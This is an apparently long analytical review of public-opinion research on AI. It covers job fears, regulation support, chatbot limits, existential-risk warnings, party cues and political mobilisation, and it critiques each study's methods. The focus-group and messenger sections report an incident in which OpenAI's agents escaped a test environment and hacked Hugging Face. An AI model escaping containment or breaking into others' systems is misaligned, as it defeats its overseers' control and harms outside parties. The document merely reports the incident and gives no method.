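People who agree that AI threatens jobs can still disagree about the remedy. Borwein and colleagues asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and who would lose from AI, then used latent class analysis to group respondents with similar patterns of answers. A significant portion of the public saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace workers' skills rather than add to them.

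The PsyPost article mentioned earlier probably describes the same study, in which beliefs about winners and losers divided voters along existing party lines. These beliefs also predicted support for policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt. So eight in ten Americans can tell AP-NORC that protecting workers is important and still disagree about whether the government should slow automation or pay for retraining. The study can't show whether the beliefs cause these policy preferences, because party loyalties may shape both.

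German data suggest that people can agree on having AI rules and still disagree about how strict they should be. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, while the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. Support was 93% among people who thought the EU's plan was not strict enough, 92% among those who thought it appropriate, and 73% among those who thought it too strict.

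Cremaschi and colleagues used a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each answer to the answers and characteristics that help predict it. They report that views on the strictness of the EU plan accounted for 32.9% of the variance in support for legal rules, voting intention for 13.4% and recent media exposure to AI for 12.3%. Their formula for these percentages is

S = Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y)

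where Y is support for legal rules and X is the factor being assessed. The top of the fraction measures how much average support differs between the groups defined by X, and the bottom measures how much individuals differ overall.

Applying this formula to the published tables gives a much smaller result. For views on strictness, the variance between groups is about 0.004. The total variance of a yes-or-no answer with 90% saying yes is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the share is about 4.5%. The same calculation gives much lower figures for voting intention and media exposure. All three published percentages make sense if they are shares of the variation that the network can predict, which is only about 14% of the total. The ranking of the three factors stays the same, but none of them explains much of the difference in Germans' support for legal rules.

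Fear that AI will become uncontrollable was almost unrelated to whether people wanted legal requirements, but closely related to how strict they wanted the rules to be. Among people who strongly agreed that they feared losing control of AI, 48% thought the EU plan was not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed. When nearly everyone wants some law, fear can't add many more supporters, but it can still influence what people want the law to do.

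Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU plan before the interview, but 92% gave an opinion on its strictness. Many were presumably reacting to the interviewer's question and to their general feelings about regulation. Cremaschi and colleagues also ruled out some arrow directions in their diagram in advance, such as from opinions about regulation to voting intention. The diagram therefore summarises which answers go together, and its arrows don't prove that one opinion causes another.

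### Limits built into chatbots

Developers also set limits on what their models will produce, and people judge those limits partly by their purpose. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, surveyed 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans in March 2024. Respondents rated how important four goals were to them when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The table shows the average ratings.

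| Goal | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and reliable information | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Preventing illegal, dangerous or harmful content | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias and treating groups fairly | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Encouraging positive social values | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans and Germans both rated encouraging social values lowest of the four goals. This goal most obviously requires a company to decide what society should be like. Democratic Party supporters in the United States and Green supporters in Germany rated all four goals higher than other respondents did. Women rated preventing harm about half a point higher than men did, and reducing bias about a third of a point higher.

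Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected strong supporters of free speech to be more critical of limits intended to make chatbots fairer or to promote social values. But people who valued free speech more gave slightly higher scores to preventing harm and reducing bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may not regard a chatbot's output as speech in the way they do a person's social media post. If so, people who oppose content moderation on social media won't necessarily oppose it for chatbots.

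Respondents may still disagree a lot despite these scores, because they supplied their own meanings for words such as "harmful" and "bias". They said what they wanted from a product without seeing a particular limit or what it would prevent.

In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans rate answers that 24 models gave to 30 political questions. Respondents, often including Democrats, saw a left-wing slant in many of the answers. They perceived less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. The study measured how answers look to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the facts favour one side.

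In July 2025 President Trump acted on the complaint about slant with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models, and gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. It doesn't cover what companies sell to other customers, but a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to take it into account when designing its models.

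Removing bias is the stated aim of both the order and the policies it attacks. An invented example shows how opposing policies can share that aim. Suppose 30% of a country's surgeons are women, but only 5% of an image generator's pictures of surgeons show women, because it learned from old photographs. Raising the figure to 30% would make the pictures more accurate, while raising it to 50% would show the profession as the developer thinks it ought to be. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch distinguish the first goal, reducing bias, from the second, promoting an ideal.

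A user who asks for four pictures and gets two of women can't tell what the developer intended. Users who trust the company may assume it corrected an error, while those who distrust it may see political manipulation.

Refusals can cause the same disagreement. Dana, the bookkeeper from Ohio, would be relieved if a chatbot refused to tell her son how to make a rifle fire automatically. If her brother-in-law were a licensed gunsmith and the chatbot refused to help him with a legal repair because the question looked similar, he might conclude that a company in California was imposing its views on guns. Both could have told Jungherr and Rauchfleisch that preventing dangerous content is very important while disagreeing about what is dangerous and whether the company should decide.

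## Experiments on warnings about AI risk

Polls measure how many people fear an AI catastrophe, but measuring the effect of a warning about one requires a survey experiment. Campaigners most need to know whether such warnings make people care less about present-day harms, and whether they make people want to act.

### The distraction claim

Many critics argue that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later a *Washington Post* article called extinction by AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

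*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that warnings of extinction distract from present-day harms. The warnings would have to produce effects such as more hype and investment, and those effects would have to cause the distraction. Each step needs its own evidence. Investment in AI did grow while the warnings spread, for example, but ChatGPT could have caused both, and more investment needn't mean less work on current harms. The paper accepts that very abstract warnings that openly play down current harms could distract people.

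The claim that extinction warnings distract from other dangers can be about individuals or institutions. Individuals might worry less about biased software after reading about extinction. Legislators, funders and editors might also spend limited time and money on the wrong danger, even if ordinary readers' worries never changed. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes the argument about institutions. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning and then praised American companies' voluntary rules. Months later she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. Distraction could explain that sequence, but so could ordinary lobbying or a fear of falling behind economically. AlgorithmWatch also suspects that companies encouraged the distraction on purpose, but surveys can't establish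 the companies' motives.

### Testing the claim on readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in three survey experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants were volunteers from the survey platform Prolific, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology.

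Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone or political slant.

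Participants then rated statements about catastrophic harms, present-day harms and benefits. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In June they used all three measures.

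The extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in February and 0.25 in June, about as much as if a quarter of readers had moved up one step. On a ten-point version of the scale in June, the average rose by 0.31 points, but the evidence for that rise was weaker.

If the extinction headlines distracted people, ratings of present-day harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

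| Rating of present-day harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

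P is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the threshold by chance alone, so they adjusted the P values to account for this.

Six of the seven changes are upward, although only the one from February is significant. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in May, narrowly misses significance and did not recur in June. Based on the unadjusted P values, a simple average of the May and June results gives a fall of about 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about 0.2, so a small drop in perceived impact is still possible. The same calculation for likelihood gives a rise of about 0.2 points, with a similar margin. Large distraction effects look very unlikely, at least straight after reading.

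Participants also thought present-day harms likelier than catastrophe, whatever they had read, but expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened.

However, rating scales let people report more worry about every risk, even though their attention is limited. Someone who spends ten minutes reading about extinction could have read about biased software instead, and a comparison with people who read nothing doesn't measure that loss. Ranking the risks would make participants choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi collected rankings in the earlier experiments, but their article reports only on capability, likelihood and impact.

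Hoes described the result cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of present problems. Some AI safety advocates have gone further. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence doesn't support rejecting the claim for institutions. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) counts the experiments as evidence against a simple version of the claim about individuals, but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

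### What a longer warning can do

In March 2026, the physicist Greg Kestin hosted an event at Harvard where people heard a much longer warning than a few headlines. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a talk, followed by a discussion with counterarguments and questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

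The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. That exaggerates the change, because people chose from wide bands and the median crossed from one band to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate and none raised it.

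This study had no control group, so it was not an experiment. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and 93% agreed beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. The results make it plausible that a long argument can move interested newcomers, but they are weak evidence about people who would never have gone.

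### Which messages people say would move them

Raising someone's estimate of a risk doesn't necessarily make them act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for the messages most likely to make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

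Their method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose. Each respondent answered 15 questions, and each question showed four of the messages at random. The respondent picked the most and the least compelling of the four. A simple score for a message is

(times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) / times shown

Each message appeared about 3,500 times across 1,063 respondents. Messages about jobs scored highest. Those about children came second and were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

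Hoes and Gilardi measured how much a text changed people's concern, so every kind of concern could have risen at once. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, one message could gain only if others lost. Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so some theme has to finish near the bottom even if all six would move people to act. Suppose 30% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 28% after reading about extinction. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, extinction would lose almost every comparison and score very badly, despite producing nearly as many signatures. The survey didn't ask anyone to sign a petition, so it is also possible that none of the messages would get anyone to sign.

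Even warnings about jobs may have less political effect than they appear to. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about employment but rarely connected it with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their own position.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the result. The theme ranked worst or second-worst in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction also warn of catastrophe, and they did better, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. So people didn't reject every message about mass death. They may respond better when the danger involves a familiar weapon and a human enemy.

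Three messages are a small sample of a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, sharply lowered the mental health average, while the other two averaged about zero. A badly written extinction message could have lowered that theme's average in the same way.

The people who ran the test also had a stake in it. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. Their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Seismic's earlier research had already pointed to jobs and relationships as the better themes, although the whole team wants governments to reduce catastrophic risk and had no obvious wish to see warnings of extinction fail. A fairer test would let people who believe in the extinction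 message write it.

To explain the result, Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that no one has shown that these mechanisms affect how people respond to warnings about AI.

Some experimental evidence supports the last explanation. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about an AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than stories built on statistics. The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from news reports. A future danger can therefore alarm people a good deal if the story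 is about a person, although the study measured concern and not willingness to act.

### When a real incident replaced the executives

In the summer of 2026 the research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which focus group members turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen, then discuss what they heard. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers one round on 28 and 29 July and another on 13 and 20 August.

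The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says future risks no longer seemed like implausible scaremongering.

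That conclusion is plausible, but the test can't establish it, because Engagious changed several things between the rounds. It removed the executives, added the incident, replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. To separate the effects of removing the executives and adding the incident, a researcher would have to assign people at random to four scripts: one with the executives, one with the incident, one with both and one with neither. Engagious instead compared one round of groups with a later one, and it published no dial scores to show how large the difference was.

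Engagious also doesn't say how many groups it held, how many people took part or who paid. If it held one group of each kind per round, there were eight. Focus groups can't show what share of the country would react the same way, and members influence one another. They are useful for showing why an argument fails, which a rating scale often can't do.

In their comments, conservative participants accepted government action grudgingly and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that regulators would be competent or that companies would obey, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

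The July groups supported all six proposed policies, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If the wider public feels the same way, campaigners for safety rules may not need to convince people that extinction is likely. Engagious also tested an opposing script about AI's benefits, which participants found weak. But Engagious argues for safety rules throughout its summary, and if the same team wrote both scripts, the AI industry's advertisers might have written a stronger opposing one.

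### Who gives the warning

Engagious' result could mean that company leaders are poor messengers, which would fit polls showing very low trust in them. People who believe that AI executives will say whatever sells may hear their warnings as boasts about their products.

The most relevant randomised test of messengers found that the choice of messenger made almost no difference, but it didn't include executives. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative information about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. A control group got no information. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a news outlet. Of the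 many outcomes measured, the messenger significantly affected only the appeal of an AI-enabled fridge, which could easily be due to chance.

Scientists and journalists are both outsiders reporting on the industry, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company leader, a former employee or a politician would do better or worse. It was also about energy use, which is less frightening than extinction and easier to check.

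Two of its other results are relevant to warnings in general. The negative message lowered people's ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points on average, but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. People can learn that something is harmful without demanding much more regulation, particularly when most already lean towards it, as they did here. The message also made people about 10 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. Worry about one harm spread to AI as a whole, whereas the distraction claim implies that worries would compete with each other.

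Research on scientific consensus is harder to apply. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a consensus among scientists increased their support for AI. Citing a consensus might also make warnings more persuasive, but scientists disagree about the risk of extinction, and a campaigner who claimed they agreed would be easy to contradict.

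Advocates are changing messengers with little evidence to guide them. The Inquirer reported in April 2026 that safety groups, after a decade of courting elite institutions, were turning to online video creators. In September, Fortune (2026) suggested that a former Anthropic researcher's warning had spread unusually far partly because he had an insider's authority and partly because the Hugging Face break-in had given people a tangible example. That is a journalist's judgement, and it has the same problem as the Engagious test, because the messenger and the incident coincided and their effects can't be separated.

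### How the results fit together

Hoes and Gilardi's finding, the low ranking of existential risk and the reaction to the Hugging Face story can all describe the same person. Suppose Dana, the bookkeeper from Ohio, reads five headlines about extinction. She now thinks a catastrophe is slightly more likely, but she is just as worried about her job. If someone then asks which message would make her write to her representative, she picks the one about jobs, because it concerns her own income. When she hears about the Hugging Face break-in, an AI escaping human control starts to seem less like fiction. She might still write only about jobs, or she might mention both.

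She might choose differently now, because the studies predate the break-in. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments date from 2024 and the ranking of messages from October 2025, so existential risk might rank higher today. Polls don't clearly show that general concern has jumped. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found 73% of Americans concerned about AI potentially threatening human survival. That is close to YouGov's figure from December 2025, though the questions were too different to compare precisely. Quinnipiac's respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which is consistent with messages about weapons doing better.

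All these studies measured people's reactions in the same session as the warning, usually after a single short text. Real campaigns repeat their messages for months while opponents respond. Repetition might increase or reduce concern, and a rebuttal might cancel the warning's effect. Surveying the same people again a few weeks later would at least show whether the effect lasts.

The most useful measurement still missing is what people do in response to a warning. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a Manifund funding proposal from the British research group Social Change Lab, describes experiments in the United States and Britain that would give people messages about job losses, AI warfare, surveillance or extinction and record actions such as signing a petition. Counting signatures after each message would show whether warnings about extinction prompt fewer people to act than warnings about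 jobs, or whether extinction only comes second when people have to choose between the two.

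## Experiments on party messages and political mobilisation

When parties start to argue about AI, public opinion may follow them. Political scientists usually explain this with party cues. Most people have no settled view on a new policy issue, and many adopt their party's position once they learn it. Some trust their party's judgment, while others want to oppose a party they dislike. Supporters of the two parties can therefore come to disagree more without learning anything new about the policy itself.

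For a party to change its supporters' views, it must take a clear position, its supporters must hear about it, and their own views must be weak enough to change. *How new issues become polarized* describes AI in its early years as an issue without established party cues, which left room for the parties to act together. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found signs of cues in 2024, when supporters of the US Democrats and the German Greens were the most in favour of limits on chatbots and their parties' leaders were making similar arguments. But people also choose a party because they agree with it, so the match doesn't show who influenced whom.

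Researchers can test the effect of party cues by assigning them at random. Ma and Miles (2025) did this for trade policy in *Uncertain Signals*, varying the positions that the parties took on a hypothetical free trade agreement. In a similar test for AI, one group might read about a law that requires licences for the most powerful models. A second group would also read that Democrats in Congress support the law and Republicans oppose it.

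In a hypothetical experiment, 66% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favour the law when they read no party labels, and 74% and 45% favour it when they do. The labels widen the partisan gap by 23 points, from 6 to 29.

Borwein and colleagues argue in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* that whether parties can exploit AI depends on who people expect to gain and lose from it. PsyPost reports that these expectations already follow party lines, so politicians could easily turn them into a partisan fight. This prediction is based on a survey, and an experiment in three countries suggests otherwise.

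### Political speeches and petitions in three countries

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested what political speeches do to people's views on AI and their willingness to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024, just before the American election. A control group read nothing. Everyone else read one of three short speeches by a fictional politician:

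- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote automation and AI.
- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and gains for "tech tycoons", and promised policies to protect workers.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both possibilities and promised both kinds of policy.

None of the speeches mentioned catastrophic risk or named a party. Afterwards, participants said whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and ticked as many as they liked from a list of nine policies. They could also choose one of three petitions to sign on Change.org, each matching one of the speeches, or decline to sign. The petitions were real, and the researchers told participants that they would send them to politicians.

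In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how each speech changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.9 |
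| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3 | −1.4 | +0.9 |

The speeches changed views on intervention in the expected directions, although the small drop after the optimistic speech is uncertain because it is significant after statistical adjustment (P = 0.033) but not in a simpler comparison (P = 0.095). Views on particular policies followed the speeches less closely. The pessimistic speech produced more support than the optimistic one for a tax on robots, and the optimistic and balanced speeches raised support for innovation tax credits by 3 to 4 points. But all three speeches, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

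Willingness to sign fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches but did not change significantly after the pessimistic one. In the United States, it fell by 5.1 points after each of the first two. In Germany and Italy, it fell by 1.4 to 3.0 points. These smaller falls could be due to chance, but so could the differences between countries.

Battiston and colleagues also conclude that the speeches reduced polarisation. They measured it with the index

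4 × O × P

where O and P are the shares of signers who choose the optimistic and the pessimistic petition. The index is 1 if signers split evenly between those two and 0 if nobody chooses one of them. In the control group, about 27% of willing signers chose the optimistic petition and 38% the pessimistic one, which gives roughly 0.4. The balanced speech lowered the index by 0.095 and the optimistic speech by 0.037, but the pessimistic speech raised it by 0.013.

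This index doesn't take signers' party affiliation into account. Its value would be the same whether every optimistic signer was a Republican and every pessimistic signer a Democrat, or both petitions drew equally on both parties. A fall in the index therefore doesn't show that a partisan gap has narrowed.

The results are also based on what people said they would do. About 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only 320 people, or about 3%, signed one on Change.org, roughly one in 15 of those who had said they would. Of the signers, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so the experiment doesn't show whether any speech changed the number of people who signed.

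### Why fewer people were willing to sign

Battiston and colleagues think AI differs from issues such as immigration because people don't know who will gain and who will lose. In their *Analysis Plan for “Beliefs and Attitudes on Automation and AI”*, they expected speeches mainly to reinforce existing beliefs and so push people further apart. Instead, the speeches mostly moved people who had disagreed with them. The fall in willingness to sign came mainly from people with no clear prior opinion. On this explanation, a party that campaigns on AI moves voters towards the middle but mobilises few of them, so it does better to campaign on something else.

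A simpler explanation may be that each speech made some people doubt the petition they would otherwise have signed, without winning them over to another. Someone ready to demand protection for workers might hear that AI will create jobs, become less sure and sign nothing. The pattern of losses fits this explanation. After the optimistic speech, most of the fall in signing came from the pessimistic petition, and after the balanced speech, nearly all of it came from the optimistic one.

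Changing minds and getting people to act may also be separate tasks. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which paid participants engaged with an AI system. An effect on their attitudes did not predict an effect on their behaviour. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while behaviour changed mostly among those who did. A speech that wins over doubters may therefore produce few new signatures. This would fit the results for the pessimistic speech, which made many more people want intervention but hardly increased the number willing to sign.

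Some of the fall may also come from the design. Participants who read a speech had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, while the control group had no test. According to the trial's registration, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), the survey software assigned people to the four groups in rotation, so the groups should have started at about the same size. By the end, the control group had 3,304 people and the three speech groups averaged about 2,705, or 18% fewer. Many people evidently gave up at the test, and those who stayed were probably more careful.

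More careful participants seem to have been less willing to sign petitions. Battiston and colleagues repeated their analysis without participants who had made several mistakes on the test, which removed nearly a third of the people who had read a speech and nobody from the control group. Willingness to sign then dropped by a further 2.4 to 3.4 points in all three speech groups, even the pessimistic one. They think their main results may therefore understate the effect of the speeches. But removing the people who agree to things most readily would probably also produce similar drops in all three groups.

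By a rough estimate, this problem could account for about a third of the reported fall. If removing 32% of readers lowers willingness by about 2.9 points, the people removed were about 9 points more willing than those who remained (2.9 / 0.32), and about 6 points more willing than readers as a whole. If the 18% who gave up were like them, their absence would lower willingness by about 1 point (0.18 × 6). Battiston and colleagues checked for uneven dropout by weighting for age, gender, education, income and employment. Their results became slightly stronger, but those characteristics may not capture patience.

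Comparing the speeches with each other avoids the problem, because everyone who read one took the test. Willingness to sign was 3.8 points lower after the optimistic speech than after the pessimistic one, and 4.3 points lower after the balanced speech, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. This is good evidence that optimistic or balanced speeches leave fewer people willing to sign than pessimistic ones do. The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's subtitle, that politicising AI reduces the potential for mobilisation.

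"Politicising" is also a strong word for speeches by an unnamed politician without a party. The speeches gave participants no reason to side with their own party or against the other, unlike a real party cue such as President Trump's posts attacking safety advocates in September 2026. The experiment also predates the partisan gap in fear of job loss that Bloom and Makridis found in early 2026. Its effects didn't last. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, they found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy.

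### When a party uses AI to deceive

In another experiment, party loyalty had little influence on how people reacted to the misuse of AI. Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, questioned 4,451 Americans in June 2024, divided about equally between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read that Democratic candidates were using AI deceptively, some read the same about Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Deceptive uses include faked videos of opponents and large numbers of automated accounts that pose as ordinary voters.

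Democrats and Republicans both thought their own party's deception broke the rules of fair campaigning, but they didn't rate it less favourably as a result. Nor did they lower their ratings of the opposing party when it was deceptive, and independents didn't lower their ratings of either party. Jungherr and colleagues had expected partisans to excuse their own side and condemn the other. They also used equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is small enough to disregard, and found no substantial change in any group's ratings.

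The texts did change what people wanted done about AI. In a separate experiment that month with 1,985 people, 38% of those who had read about deceptive campaigning agreed that developing and using powerful AI should stop immediately and be forbidden for now, compared with 29% of the control group. With about 497 people in each group, the margin of error on this 9-point difference is about 6 points. The same text also increased support for stricter rules on AI in elections and for putting safety ahead of innovation.

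In the experiment that named parties, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats in the control groups supported the halt. Support among Democrats rose significantly after they read about deception, whichever party was responsible. If they had been reacting mainly as partisans, Republican deception should have affected them more than Democratic deception, so they seem to have blamed the technology at least as much as the politicians who used it.

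Jungherr and colleagues worry that parties can therefore deceive voters with little damage to themselves while creating demand for rules that also block useful AI. That demand may be weaker than it looks. Participants only had to agree or disagree with a halt, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban was much lower when voters could choose safety standards instead. The experiment is evidence that a concrete misuse of AI makes people want more restrictions, but it is weaker evidence that nearly four in ten Americans would insist on a halt.

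### Famous quotations without their speakers

In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Institute for Family Studies, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested statements by five prominent people. The institute is an American think tank that has warned against stopping states from regulating AI. Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names and randomised only the order of the quotations, so the results measure reactions to the messages, not to the speakers.

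| Source of the quotation | Main point | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must exercise moral judgement | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI harms working people and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will improve life by speeding up science | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser | The US must cut red tape so its companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be civilisation's best creation, and developing it is a duty | 32% |

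Only 18% disagreed with Altman's statement and 21% with Sacks's, and in both cases more people agreed than disagreed. Andreessen's divided people almost evenly, with 31% against. Toscano and Stone conclude that sweeping praise of AI has limited appeal, which is fair for Andreessen's quotation. But each person is represented by only one quotation, and the quotations differ in length, tone and how much a reader must accept to agree with them. Few people would object to the Pope's request for justice and reverence for life, whatever they thought about regulation.

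Naming the speakers might have changed the results considerably. A Republican might like Sacks's argument more after learning that he worked for Trump, and a listener who distrusts Altman might dismiss Altman's as a sales pitch. Testing this would require attributing the same sentence to different people at random. *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation* (Mitts and Raviv, 2024) describes an experiment that varies both the content of a message and its source, though the summary gives no results.

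Toscano and Stone randomised party labels in another part of their survey. They told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, and asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Candidates of both parties gained support if they favoured making AI companies liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates lost support, even among Republican-leaning voters, if they favoured preemption (a federal law limiting what states can regulate).

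Republican leaders in Washington had been pushing for preemption, so these voters were not simply following their party, though many may not have known its position. The experiment also measured how a policy affects views of a candidate, whereas party cue theory is about how a party affects views of a policy. Toscano and Stone advise caution about stated voting intentions. Their conclusion that no pro-AI position wins votes is too strong, because they also found that Republicans in Democratic states favoured Republican candidates who supported preemption.

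### A trial on economic and cultural identity

People may also react to AI as members of groups other than parties. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered an experiment at Villanova University to test this, with fieldwork due to end on 1 November 2026. Participants first say what they expect from AI. One group then reflects on belonging to an economic group, another on belonging to a cultural group, and a third does neither. Each participant then divides $100 among four organisations that deal with different economic and social consequences, and says which AI policies they support.

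Wang has posted no results in the registry. Wang plans to recruit 600 to 800 people, which is enough to detect only fairly large differences between two groups, of about 0.24 to 0.28 standard deviations or more. Battiston and colleagues found a 3-point fall in willingness to sign, which is about 0.06 standard deviations, so Wang's trial would probably miss an effect of that size. The trial doesn't name parties either, but it could show whether the same worries about AI lead to different choices when people think of themselves as workers or as members of a culture.

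## Studies of lawmakers and AI legislation

American states passed their first AI rules with votes from both parties, but party divisions appeared within two years. In *How new issues become polarized*, the political scientists Robin Jacobson, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff try to explain why. They combine a survey of state legislators with case studies of laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022.

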